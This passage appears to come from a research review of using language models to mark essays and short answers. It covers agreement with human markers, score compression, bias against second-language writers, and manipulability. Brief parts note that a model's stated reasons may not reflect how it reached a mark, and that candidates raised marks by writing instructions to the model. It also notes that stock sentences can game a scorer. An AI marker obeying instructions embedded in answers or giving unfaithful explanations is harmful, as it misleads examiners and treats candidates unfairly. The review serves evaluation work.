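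Much depends on how reliable that guide is. Williamson warns that the probability a model assigns to its next token indicates how likely the wording is, not how likely the mark is to be right. Asking the model how confident it is can also mislead. Checking whether repeated runs disagree would probably flag the answer "room for more". It could miss the answer about the puddle getting wider, because every run might apply the rubric literally and return the same low mark. A test maker should therefore also send people a random sample of the answers the model seems certain about.

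People may do worse at checking work than at doing it themselves, particularly when most of what they check is correct. One safeguard is to hide the machine's mark from them. No More Marking's *Double Marker* describes a system for GCSE practice exams that does this. The system uses AI comparisons to rank the scripts, and teachers mark a small sample with the exam board's mark scheme, without seeing the AI's marks. Software then adjusts the AI scale to fit the teachers' marks. A senior marker reviews large differences and can overrule the AI. The company piloted the system in 14 schools in summer 2026 and reports that heads of department found the marks accurate. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with new human marks on scripts outside the sample.

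### Why written reasons may not explain the mark

A model can give fluent reasons for every mark, and 21 of the 46 studies in Favero and colleagues' review asked for reasons or feedback. These reasons are more output from the process that produced the mark, not a record of how the model arrived at it. Williamson cites research showing that the reasoning steps a model reports do not necessarily reflect how it reached its answer. That research was not about marking, but there is no obvious reason why marking would be an exception.

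Suppose a model gives the first puddle answer 2 marks and writes that the pupil has not explained why drier air matters. The missing apostrophe in "theres" or the answer's length might have influenced the mark instead. A tester can check by changing one thing at a time. Adding a clause about drier air should raise the mark, and correcting the apostrophe should not change it. Each version needs several runs because the mark may vary even when the answer stays the same. If correcting the apostrophe consistently changes the mark, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

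Human markers cannot fully explain their decisions either. Williamson cites psychological research on this, and Christodoulou has asked whether human markers are black boxes too. The comparison is fair, but it gives no reason to trust a model's explanation more than a person's. Testing which changes to an answer alter the mark is better evidence of how either of them marks than the explanation they give.

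A person who checks the written reasons against the answer can still find faults, such as words the pupil never wrote or a sentence that earns a mark but was left out. Reasons that sound plausible are more dangerous, because a busy checker may accept them without reading the answer carefully.

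## How closely do machine marks agree with human marks?

In recent trials, agreement between language models and human markers has ranged from almost none to slightly better than a single human marker achieves. The trials differ in the type of work marked, how widely candidates' ability varied, and whether developers had trained the model on marks from the same exam. Agreement also depends on the human marks used for comparison, which contain errors.

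### How well do human markers agree?

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of university marking. In the first, from 1997, the correlation between first and second markers on a British psychology degree ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory courses. In the second, from 1990, pairs of examiners marked exam answers without seeing each other's marks, and the correlations between their marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.72.

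The correlation between human markers limits how closely a machine's marks can correlate with theirs. If two markers are equally good, their correlation estimates the reliability of their marks, and the square root of that reliability is the highest correlation a machine can reach with either marker. On a course where markers correlate at 0.47, even a machine that judged quality perfectly would correlate at only 0.69 with one of them. On a course where they correlate at 0.93, it could reach 0.96. A machine–human correlation of 0.65 would therefore be excellent on the first course and poor on the second.

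In Estonia's national school-leaving essay exam, two experts mark each essay independently and the candidate receives the average, but a third expert steps in if the two marks differ by more than 30%. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened to 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. Only about 1% of candidates appealed, but 51% of the 69 appeals in 2023 and 60% of the 96 in 2024 raised the score. Candidates with a good case are more likely to appeal, so these rates do not mean that half of all marks were too low.

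### 761 psychology assignments

Corsi and colleagues tested three general models on 761 undergraduate psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham. Students submitted the work between 2022 and 2025 as coursework, take-home exams and supervised exams, according to 张 (2026) in *AI与人*. Staff had already marked it for the students' degrees when OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash marked it zero-shot in March 2026. All three companies have since released newer models.

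The researchers wrote 27 prompts by combining three options for each of three features. They included no rubric, a condensed one or the university's full one. They left out typical marks, gave the usual distribution of grades, or gave the distribution and told the model to avoid bunching its marks in the middle. Finally, they asked for a mark directly, for a judgement on each criterion, or for a degree class before the mark. They tried every prompt on a fifth of the assignments, chose the one that produced the smallest errors for each model, and used it to mark the other 608.

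British universities mark out of 100. A mark of 70 or more is a first, the 60s are an upper second, the 50s a lower second and the 40s a third. These are the results for the 608 assignments.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| Best QWK, including combined models | 0.616 | 0.420 | 0.345 |
| Best QWK for one model | 0.609 (GPT-5.4) | 0.409 (Claude) | 0.334 (Claude) |
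| Best rank correlation for one model | 0.67 (GPT-5.4) | 0.46 (Claude) | 0.43 (Claude) |
| Same degree class as the human mark | 55–62% | 48–57% | 34–37% |
| Average error, in marks | 5.0–6.3 | 5.1–5.9 | 8.3–8.6 |

The last two rows give the range across the three models. At Cambridge, GPT-5.4's correlation was within the range that human markers have achieved with one another. At the other two universities, the best model's correlation was just below that range. But each assignment had only one official mark, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement at Manchester Metropolitan came from inconsistent human marking.

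The three models' combined average error was 3.1 marks higher for Manchester Metropolitan than for Cambridge. The universities also award different mixtures of grades, but giving both the same mixture would reduce the gap by only about 0.4 marks. Even on work that staff had marked in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge.

No prompt was best for every model. Depending on the prompt, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, Claude's from 10.5 to 11.7 and GPT-5.4's from 8.8 to 9.5. The full rubric didn't help any of them, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks. Telling the models the usual distribution of grades reduced Claude's and Gemini's errors by about half a mark. Instructing them to resist bunching didn't help any of them and made Claude slightly less accurate. The best prompt also differed between universities,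 but some of those differences were probably due to chance, since one university had only 27 trial assignments.

### Score compression

All three models pulled marks towards about 61. An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a model turns the human mark h into a machine mark m by the rule

m = 65 + 0.4(h − 65)

| Human mark (h) | 45 | 55 | 65 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
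| Machine mark (m) | 57 | 61 | 65 | 67 | 71 |

The gap between the weakest and strongest work shrinks from 35 marks to 14. Work marked 45 rises from a third to a lower second, and work marked 70 falls from a first to an upper second. The same model would look generous in a class that averaged 55 and harsh in one that averaged 75.

Corsi and colleagues found stronger compression than in the invented rule, which has a slope of 0.4. Their slopes were 0.25 for GPT-5.4, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.30 for Claude. Two assignments that staff had marked 10 points apart therefore received machine marks only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average. Work that staff had marked below 50 received nearly 12 marks too many, and firsts received nearly 12 too few.

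Some of this would also appear with a human second marker. An essay with a very high mark is more likely than most to have had a generous marker, so a second marker will tend to give it a lower mark. When two markers spread their marks equally widely, the slope between their marks equals their correlation, which the 1997 study found to be 0.47 to 0.93. The models' slopes of 0.25 to 0.30 should therefore be compared with that range rather than with 1, and they are still well below it.

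Rescaling a model's marks can restore their spread, but it also enlarges the model's random errors. When Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 to each of Claude's marks, QWK rose from 0.393 to 0.459 and the average error fell from 7.4 marks to 6.7. Stretching the marks to match the human spread raised QWK further, to 0.491, but increased the average error to 7.6. A university that reported only QWK would choose the stretch, although it would leave marks further from the human marks on average.

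### Would a panel of models do better?

Universities use second markers partly because two people's random errors tend to cancel out. Corsi and colleagues combined their three models in four ways, including a plain average and one weighted towards the more accurate models. The weighted average's QWK differed from the best single model's by −0.002 at Cambridge, 0.010 at Manchester Metropolitan and 0.011 at Nottingham, all differences that could be due to chance. Averaging still reduced the risk of relying on a weaker model, because the best model varied between universities and nobody would have known in advance which it was.

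Averaging cannot remove compression that all the models share. It also does little for the remaining errors if they are correlated. When n markers have equally large errors with a correlation of r, averaging their marks multiplies the typical error by

√((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

Averaging the marks from three models cuts the error by only 8%, compared with 42% for three independent markers, because the models' errors are correlated. The correlations were 0.74 to 0.78 after allowing for the human mark, and the 8% figure assumes a correlation of 0.76.

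Corsi and colleagues found that all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% they would have expected if the errors were independent. They conclude that checking one model's mark with another may reinforce a shared bias. That warning is sensible, although in some of these cases the models may have been right and the one human marker wrong. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with staff, so agreement among models is weak evidence that a mark is correct.

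When each model marked 165 assignments five times, the correlation between runs was at least 0.97, and the degree class stayed the same for 87% to 99% of assignments, depending on the model. Even for the least stable model, random variation was much smaller than the disagreement with staff, so marking the same essay again would not have removed that disagreement.

### Other trials of general models

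Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found even weaker agreement between human marks and those of older and smaller models. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Scout on two sets of school essays and one set by university students learning English. On the school essays, the QWK between two human markers was 0.72, but no model's QWK with the human marks exceeded 0.30. The best result on the learners' essays was 0.34. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones, and adding two marked examples to the prompt only sometimes helped.

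The models ranked essays better than these figures suggest. On one of the school sets, Llama 3's marks had a correlation of 0.57 with the human marks, even though its QWK was below 0.30. A marker's overall harshness and narrow range don't affect correlation, but both lower QWK. When Mathew and colleagues read the essays with the largest disagreements, they found that the models had often been lenient with short, undeveloped essays that addressed the question, and hard on well-argued ones with small spelling or punctuation errors.

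Jiao, Song and Lee (2026), in *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, separated a marker's habits from the quality of the work. They used a many-facet Rasch model, which extends the item response models that testers use for questions. In its usual form, the odds of an essay receiving mark k instead of k − 1 are given by

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − b − c − τₖ

Here θ is the writer's ability, b the difficulty of the task, c the marker's severity, and τₖ the difficulty of reaching that mark. A consistently severe marker has a high c, which testers can correct for. Jiao and colleagues compared ten models with expert markers on two types of writing task. The models were ChatGPT 3.5, 4 and 4o, OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5, 1.5 Pro and 2.0, and DeepSeek V3 and R1. ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally scored accurately and consistently,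 with smaller rater effects. But the sample was small, and Jiao and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models.

In August 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) covered a paper that found AI tools were typically more generous than human markers. This is probably the Cardiff University and University of Melbourne study that Chinese outlets had covered two days earlier. IT之家's *卡迪夫大学新研究：AI尚无法像人类教师一样可靠地批改作业* (2026) says the researchers had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays. DoNews' *研究显示AI批改学生论文可靠性不足* (2026) reports that average AI and human marks differed by up to 16.1 marks, that the gap on a single essay reached up to 40 marks, and that the marks bunched in the middle. An AI wrote the DoNews summary, so its figures are provisional.

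Language models do not always mark generously, however. In Corsi and colleagues' study, every model was slightly harsh on average at all three universities, by 0.8 to 4.2 marks. Compression could make a model generous or harsh on average, depending on how strong the students are.

### More favourable results from Estonia and France

Karjus and colleagues tested general models on essays from Estonia's national trial exams of spring 2024, 781 by 9th-grade pupils and 764 by 12th-grade pupils. Two people had marked each essay on nine criteria worth up to 27 points in total. The researchers sent each essay to a model nine times, once for each criterion. Marking all the 9th-grade essays with GPT-4.1 cost about $20.

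| Model | Grade | Average difference from human marks | Average error, out of 27 | Totals within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| o4-mini | 9 | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12 | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

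Karjus and colleagues conclude that models can mark these essays about as well as people. The 9th-grade results partly support this, but the 12th-grade results do not. GPT-4.1 gave the 12th-graders nearly 5 points too many, when the human average was about 14, and a stricter prompt barely helped. The "human range" in the last column is also generous. The researchers added up the lower of the two human marks on each criterion to get the bottom of the range, and the higher marks to get the top. If one marker gives 2 and 1 on two criteria and the other gives 1 and 2, both totals are 3, but the range runs from 2 to 4.

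The strongest results come from the *Test de connaissance du français*, a French language test whose results people use to apply for French citizenship or to immigrate to Canada. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) trained versions of CamemBERT, a small French language model, rather than prompting a general one. They used about 27,000 essays from the test, each marked by at least two people. The best version combined CamemBERT's predictions with measures such as vocabulary and the number of errors to place essays on the six levels of the Common European Framework, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (close to mastery).

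The final check used 961 other essays, each marked by a panel of 9 to 55 people. A large panel's verdict contains much less random error than one person's mark. The trained model's agreement with the panel, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.92, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for two randomly chosen human markers. The model gave 67% of essays exactly the same level as the panel, and the humans did so for 59% and 65%. The test's operator now uses an automated scoring engine alongside human markers, who can catch problems that the model misses, such as off-topic essays.

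### Short answers, by subject

For short answers, agreement depends heavily on what the marker must decide. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reviews several recent trials. In mathematics and English, Frohn and colleagues had 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, mark answers as correct or incorrect. Agreement rose when the prompt included the marking criteria as well as the question, and rose again when it included examples. In university courses, Emirtekin and Özarslan found moderate agreement between teachers and GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. The models did better on criteria about facts and definitions than on those that required inference. In both trials, the models agreed with one another more than they agreed with people, and more than people agreed with one another.

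Baumartz and colleagues' study covers economics and medicine. Its 631 answers, written by German students, are usually a paragraph or two long, but most of the 103 marking criteria resemble those for short answers. For example, a medical criterion might be whether the student named the most likely diagnosis. Two to five people marked each answer. The researchers tried 15 downloadable models with many prompts, replaced one human marker at a time with a model, and checked whether agreement in the group fell. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but allows for more than two markers.

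For 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace a human marker without lowering agreement. Llama 3.3 70B was most often the best model. The researchers call the result an ensemble because different models did best on different criteria. They did not average the models' marks, so the result is consistent with the finding that averaging helps little.

The 91 successes are a best case. The researchers tested an average of about 200 combinations of model, prompt and replaced marker per criterion, and only 15% of all combinations kept agreement from falling. They chose the successful combinations using the same answers they tested them on, so some probably succeeded by luck. The human markers also often agreed poorly with each other. Their alpha was 0.035, barely above chance, on whether an answer about energy saving reached a clear conclusion. Only 5 of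 the 31 economics criteria and 32 of the 72 medical ones reached even a tentatively acceptable level. A model can match markers who disagree that much without marking well, and replacing an unusual marker can raise agreement even if that marker was the only one who was right.

### Why the results differ so much

The table compares the essay studies.

| Study | Work marked | Trained on that exam's marks? | Machine against human marks | Human markers |
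|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | Psychology assignments | No | QWK 0.28–0.61 | Not measured |
| Mathew and colleagues | School essays | No | QWK below 0.30 | QWK 0.72 with each other |
| Karjus and colleagues | Estonian essays, grade 9 | No | Average error 2.7–4.2 of 27 | Not reported for totals |
| Karjus and colleagues | Estonian essays, grade 12 | No | Average error 3.4–5.0 of 27 | Not reported for totals |
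| Wilkens and colleagues | French language test | Yes | QWK 0.92 against a panel | QWK 0.88–0.89 against a panel |

Differences in task and rubric account for part of the gap. A language test should reward vocabulary and penalise errors, and software can detect both. In the French essays, the frequency of errors alone correlated at −0.79 with the candidate's level. Markers should judge a psychology essay mainly on its argument and use of evidence, which are harder to assess from the text's surface. The two Estonian exams used similar rubrics, but the older pupils had to write longer essays, use more sources and argue at a more abstract level.

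A wider *range of ability* raises the agreement figures even when marking is equally accurate. Suppose a marker's errors have a standard deviation of 5 marks. If the candidates' true marks have a standard deviation of 15, the correlation between two such markers is 15² / (15² + 5²), or 0.90. If the true marks have a standard deviation of only 5, it is 0.50. The French test covers everyone from beginners to near-native writers, while undergraduates on one degree are much more alike. But range cannot explain all the differences in agreement, because Manchester Metropolitan had the widest spread of marks of the three universities and the lowest agreement.

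*Local calibration* probably matters most in the French case. The model learned the boundaries between that test's levels from the 27,000 marked essays. A general model has to infer the standard from a few sentences, and work described as "good" may earn different marks at different universities. In a smaller comparison in Estonia, programs trained on the trial essays' own marks did as well as the general models, or better, on language criteria such as punctuation. Part of their advantage came from being able to give fractions of a mark, which the general models could not do.

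None of these studies tested the same model with and without local training on the same essays, so they cannot show how much each factor contributed.

### Agreement does not establish validity

Machine and human markers can agree on a mark for different reasons. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity. Five of these were reliably related to human marks, and 20 to the three models' combined marks. A summary of the features, together with the university, explained 11% of the variation in human marks and 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks. Longer work and richer vocabulary went with higher marks from both humans and models, while complex sentences went with higher marks only from the models.

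Random error, which no feature can explain, is greater in human marks but accounts for only part of the gap. Even if half the variation in human marks were random, the features would explain only about 22% of the rest. The models therefore seem to give more weight to style than staff do, although a correlation cannot show what caused a mark.

The French model had a similar weakness despite its excellent agreement. Human markers placed one essay at level B1 for its fluency and sentence structure, but the model put it at A1, two levels lower, apparently because of its many misspellings. Such cases are rare enough to barely affect a QWK of 0.92. High average agreement can also hide lower marks for a particular group, or marks that candidates can raise by writing instructions to the model, as Karjus and colleagues did in a small test.

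Even strong agreement leaves much uncertain about what a machine's marks measure. Suppose that machine marks correlate at r₁ with human marks, and human marks correlate at r₂ with the ability the test is meant to measure. The machine's correlation with that ability must then lie between

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If human marks have a correlation of 0.8 with the ability being tested, and machine marks have a correlation of 0.8 with human marks, the correlation between machine marks and the ability could be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. Machine marks might measure the ability better than human marks do, or much worse, and comparing more machine marks with human marks could not show which.

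Wilkens and colleagues draw on a 2012 framework for automated scoring that treats agreement as one of five kinds of evidence. Under the framework, QWK with human marks should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between human markers. The other four kinds of evidence concern whether the scoring fits what the test is meant to measure, whether the results hold for other tasks, what happens when people use the scores, and how the scores relate to independent measures. Wilkens and colleagues had no independent measures for the French test. A university could use results from later supervised exams, checking whether machine marks on first-year essays predict them as well as human marks do.

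## Are machine marks fair, and can they be manipulated?

A machine that agrees well with human markers overall can still mark one group of candidates too low. It can also reward features unrelated to what the test is meant to measure, and candidates can learn to supply those features.

### Comparing groups at equal human marks

The usual fairness test checks whether the machine gives one group lower marks than another on essays that received the same human mark. Score compression can make a simple comparison of averages misleading when the groups differ in ability. The invented example below has 100 essays by first-language writers and 100 by second-language writers, marked from 1 to 5.

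| Human mark | First-language essays | Average machine mark | Machine minus human | Second-language essays | Average machine mark | Machine minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2.6 | +0.6 | 50 | 2.4 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 3.1 | +0.1 | 30 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 50 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 20 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| All | 100 | 3.25 | −0.05 | 100 | 2.75 | +0.05 |

At every human mark, the machine gives second-language writers 0.2 less than first-language writers. The averages in the bottom row make it seem to favour second-language writers slightly because more of their essays were weak, and compression raised the marks of weak essays.

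Even the gap of 0.2 may overstate the bias, because human marks contain random error. If an essay gets a 4 in a group that averages 2.7, a generous marker is a likelier explanation than in a group that averages 3.3. In classical test theory, the average true score of a group's essays that received the mark X is

reliability × X + (1 − reliability) × group average

With a reliability of 0.8 in both groups, second-language essays would truly be worse than other essays with the same human mark by 0.2 × (3.3 − 2.7), or 0.12. Up to 0.12 of the gap could therefore come from errors in the human marks. Averaging several human marks for each essay reduces this problem.

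The human marks may also be biased. If markers take off half a mark for foreign-sounding phrasing that the rubric does not mention, a machine trained on their marks will learn to do the same, and comparing its marks with theirs will show no difference between the groups. To find this bias, experts could re-mark the essays after an editor has corrected only the phrasing, or researchers could check whether students from both groups with the same mark do equally well on later courses. The second check is weaker if the later markers share the bias.

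### English learners in third and fourth grade

The choice of measure can change which marker looks fairer. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared three language models with PEG, the current version of Ellis Page's program, which combines more than 800 features. The 541 essays came from third- and fourth-graders in a US school district where about a third of the third-graders and nearly half of the fourth-graders were still learning English. Professional markers had given each essay a total score from 6 to 30. The table shows the language models' results with the best of three prompts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant group difference.

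| | PEG | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWK with human marks, other pupils | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| QWK with human marks, English learners | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Extra error for English learners, in points | +0.69* | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| Extra variation that group explains at equal human marks | 0.6% | 1.0%* | 0.9%* | 1.6%* |

PEG's marks differed from the human marks by 0.69 of a point more for English learners than for other pupils, while the language models showed no significant gap of this kind. But when Huang and Wilson controlled for the human mark, only the language models showed a significant difference between the two groups.

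This conflict is smaller than it looks, because PEG's 0.6% and Gemini's 0.9% are nearly the same, although only one was statistically significant. All the effects at equal human marks are small, and the percentages do not show which group lost marks. The study therefore supports the claim that PEG made larger errors on English learners' essays, but it does not show that the language models marked these pupils' essays more fairly than PEG did. Huang works for Measurement Incorporated, which owns PEG.

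### Eleven first languages

A much larger study, Gayed's *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), found a clearer pattern. Gayed fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 27B on 480 essays about other topics, then used it to mark 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The model marked on a scale from 0 to 5, but the public data show only whether human markers placed each essay in a low, medium or high band.

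The model chose the same band as the human markers for 76% to 80% of essays, whatever the writer's first language. These agreement rates alone would not reveal that the errors ran in opposite directions for different language groups. Of the essays that human markers put in the high band, the model also rated 86% of those by German speakers high, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. Of the essays in the human markers' low band, the model put 52% of those by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers. The European group's average mark was higher than the East Asian group's in every band, by 0.21 points among low essays, 0.33 among medium ones and 0.30 among high ones.

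The mix of writers' languages in the training essays does not explain the gap. Korean speakers wrote 56 of those essays and Spanish speakers wrote 52, yet the model marked Korean speakers low for their band and Spanish speakers high.

The width of the bands explains some of the 0.33-point gap. The medium band runs from 2.5 to 3.5, and essays from a stronger group tend to fall nearer the top. Gayed could not separate this effect from bias without the original marks, but the published share of each language's essays in each band allows a rough estimate. If the marks within each language follow a bell curve, the true difference between the two regions' medium-band essays would be about 0.1 points. Random error in the human marks could add up to another 0.1. That leaves part of the gap unexplained, so some bias is likely.

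Gayed also cites a study by Liu, Qi and Lu, in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 marked essays from four of the same language groups and marked German speakers most generously. The pattern is therefore probably not limited to Gemma, although both studies used the same collection of essays.

Researchers can avoid the matching problem by changing an answer's style while keeping its content the same. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama model and Qwen 2.5 72B gave essays lower marks when the wording was informal or non-native. The models did not penalise mathematics answers in this way, but they gave most of them nearly full marks, so a penalty would have been hard to detect. The essay penalty is fair only if phrasing is part of what the essay is meant to assess.

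### Can a model tell who wrote an essay?

A school can leave names and backgrounds out of the prompt, but the writing still contains clues about the student. *Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students’ Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), a Monash University study, tested GPT-4o on a collection of more than 25,000 school essays. The model could partly infer a writer's first-language background. Its marking errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native.

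This does not prove that the inference affected the marks, because essays with the most unusual phrasing are probably the easiest to identify as non-native and may also be the hardest to mark. *Beyond the Score*, presented at the AERA meeting in April 2026, provides stronger evidence. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V2 marked 652 pieces of writing by adolescents, with and without information about the writers. The information changed the scores and the stated reasons, which often gave more weight to formal structure and less to emotional depth or cultural expression. Leaving such information out of the prompt is therefore a sensible precaution.

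In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, ETS researchers Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) asked whether models could help correct unfairness by writing extra training essays for groups with few examples. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o five student essays at a time, all from one racial or ethnic group, and prompted them to infer the group and write in the same style. The inference was right for about a third of the resulting essays, compared with a fifth expected from random guessing among the five groups. The most common inference was "Asian" for GPT-4 and "White" for GPT-4o, whichever group the examples came from.

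Badola and colleagues then trained a small scoring model on 10,875 student essays, with and without the generated essays. They measured bias on 2,000 other essays as the average machine mark minus the average human mark, in standard deviations.

| Training data | Lowest group | Highest group | Spread between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays only | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Plus GPT-4 essays, group inferred correctly | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
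| Plus GPT-4 essays, group inferred wrongly | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Plus GPT-4o essays, group inferred correctly | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Plus GPT-4o essays, group inferred wrongly | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With the extra essays, the machine marks moved closer to the human marks in every group, and Badola and colleagues conclude that such essays can reduce bias. But the last column shows that the differences between groups did not shrink. The original model had been too generous to all groups by nearly the same amount, so subtracting a constant from every mark would have helped about as much. Essays based on a wrong inference also worked about as well as the others, so the improvement probably did not come from imitating how a group writes.

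### Length, polish and copied text

Older scoring programs often gave higher marks to longer answers, even when the extra text added nothing. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, cite a test of a neural scoring system in which pasting in a second copy of an essay raised its mark by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6. They ran similar tests on a newer system at Acuity Insights, the testing company where they work. In this system, GPT-5 models look for specific features of an answer, such as a suggestion for resolving a disagreement, and a regression formula turns the features into a score from 1 to 5.

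Walsh and Ivan changed 545 short answers to questions about how to handle situations at work or in a study group. The test is meant to measure skills such as collaboration, not writing quality.

| Change to the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Answer pasted in twice | 2.82 |
| Scenario restated, making the answer 77% longer | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
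| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 |
| Random errors in 50% of characters | 1.70 |
| Rewritten at a third-grade reading level | 2.89 |
| Rewritten at a thirteenth-grade reading level | 3.22 |
| Answer to another question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Answer to a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Padding an answer did not raise the score the system gave, and copying lowered it. The system also handled text with so many spelling errors that a person could barely read it. That tolerance suits a test of collaboration but not one of written English.

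Two results suggest ways that candidates could gain marks. The stock sentence raised the average by only 0.17, but it reduced the standard deviation from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained the most. Answers to another question about the same skill still averaged 2.38, and only 13% of them received the lowest score. A candidate with nothing to say could therefore gain marks by memorising a good answer about collaboration and using it for any question on that skill. A separate check for off-topic answers would help, because a low score alone does not identify them.

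These results may not apply to other language model markers. The regression formula limits how much a general impression of polish can affect the score, but a model that assigns a mark directly has no such limit. In the UK study of psychology assignments, for example, general models seemed to give more weight to style than staff did. A school that uses a general model would have to repeat Walsh and Ivan's tests with its own prompt and questions, which requires only a set of altered answers and a second round of marking.

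### Do machine markers favour machine-written text?

In Estonia, Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the 12th-grade exam and then mark them using a strict prompt. It gave 19 essays the full 27 points and one essay 26. With the same prompt, it gave students' essays an average of 18.2.

GPT-4.1's essays may have earned their high marks through quality rather than favouritism, since the model had received guidance based on the rubric before writing. Human markers have also given model-written essays high marks. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), trained markers from the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school, scored essays by several models without knowing that a machine had written any of them. Average scores were between 4 and 5 out of 6. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed marks that three Korean language students gave to six school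 pupils' essays and 24 essays by models. The models' essays averaged 71.8 out of 100 and the pupils' 53.4. Spelling and a suitably formal style accounted for 45% of the gap. The pupils scored highest, or tied for highest, on creativity and natural phrasing, although the three students agreed poorly on those criteria.

A machine shows favouritism if it adds more to the marks of model-written work than human markers do. The test for this is like the test for group bias, but it compares work by the source of the text instead of the writer's background. It would require human marks for the Estonian model's essays, which Karjus and colleagues do not report. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) made this kind of comparison for written feedback on students' work. Models rated their own feedback higher than experts did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower. For essays, *Does AI Homogenize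 Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Bevilacqua and colleagues, who found that language model markers tend to rate text by GPT models more favourably than human writing.

A model may favour its own writing because the wording is predictable to it. A text's perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts its words. Inoshita and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 gives higher scores to text with low perplexity, and models tend to produce such text. If this explains the preference, a model used as a marker should favour other models' text as well as its own. It might also mark down unusual but correct phrasing by a second-language writer, though none of these studies tested that link.

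Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested whether models prefer their own text, using 21,828 choices from an earlier experiment. Five models had each chosen between a person's description of a product, research paper or film and a description written by one of the five. On products, the models chose GPT-4's description over the person's 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time. Any extra preference for a model's own text was small or absent, as models chose their own only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences predicted (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

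*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models strongly preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones by people, even after the researchers controlled for quality. This need not contradict Żatuchin, because a model that prefers its own résumé to a person's might prefer another model's just as much. Findings about product descriptions and résumés may not apply to essays, and the five models in Żatuchin's analysis are now old. Exam boards would need to repeat the test with their own questions and current markers.

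Suppose the preference does extend to essays, and a chatbot's edits would raise an essay by 4 marks out of 100 with human markers and by 7 with the machine. The extra 3 marks would reward the choice of writing tool and, when places are limited, disadvantage candidates who worked alone. If different models share the preference, candidates would not need to know which one the exam board uses. They could have any chatbot mark and revise a draft repeatedly, and some of the changes might raise the machine's mark without improving the essay for a human reader. The board could not solve the problem by buying its marking model from a different company.

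Edited essays may also become harder to tell apart. Inoshita and colleagues had a GPT-5 model revise 1,375 student essays with three prompts. Variation in how the essays linked their ideas fell by 70% to 78%. A marker that gives much weight to such links would then have little basis for distinguishing candidates.

### Instructions hidden in answers

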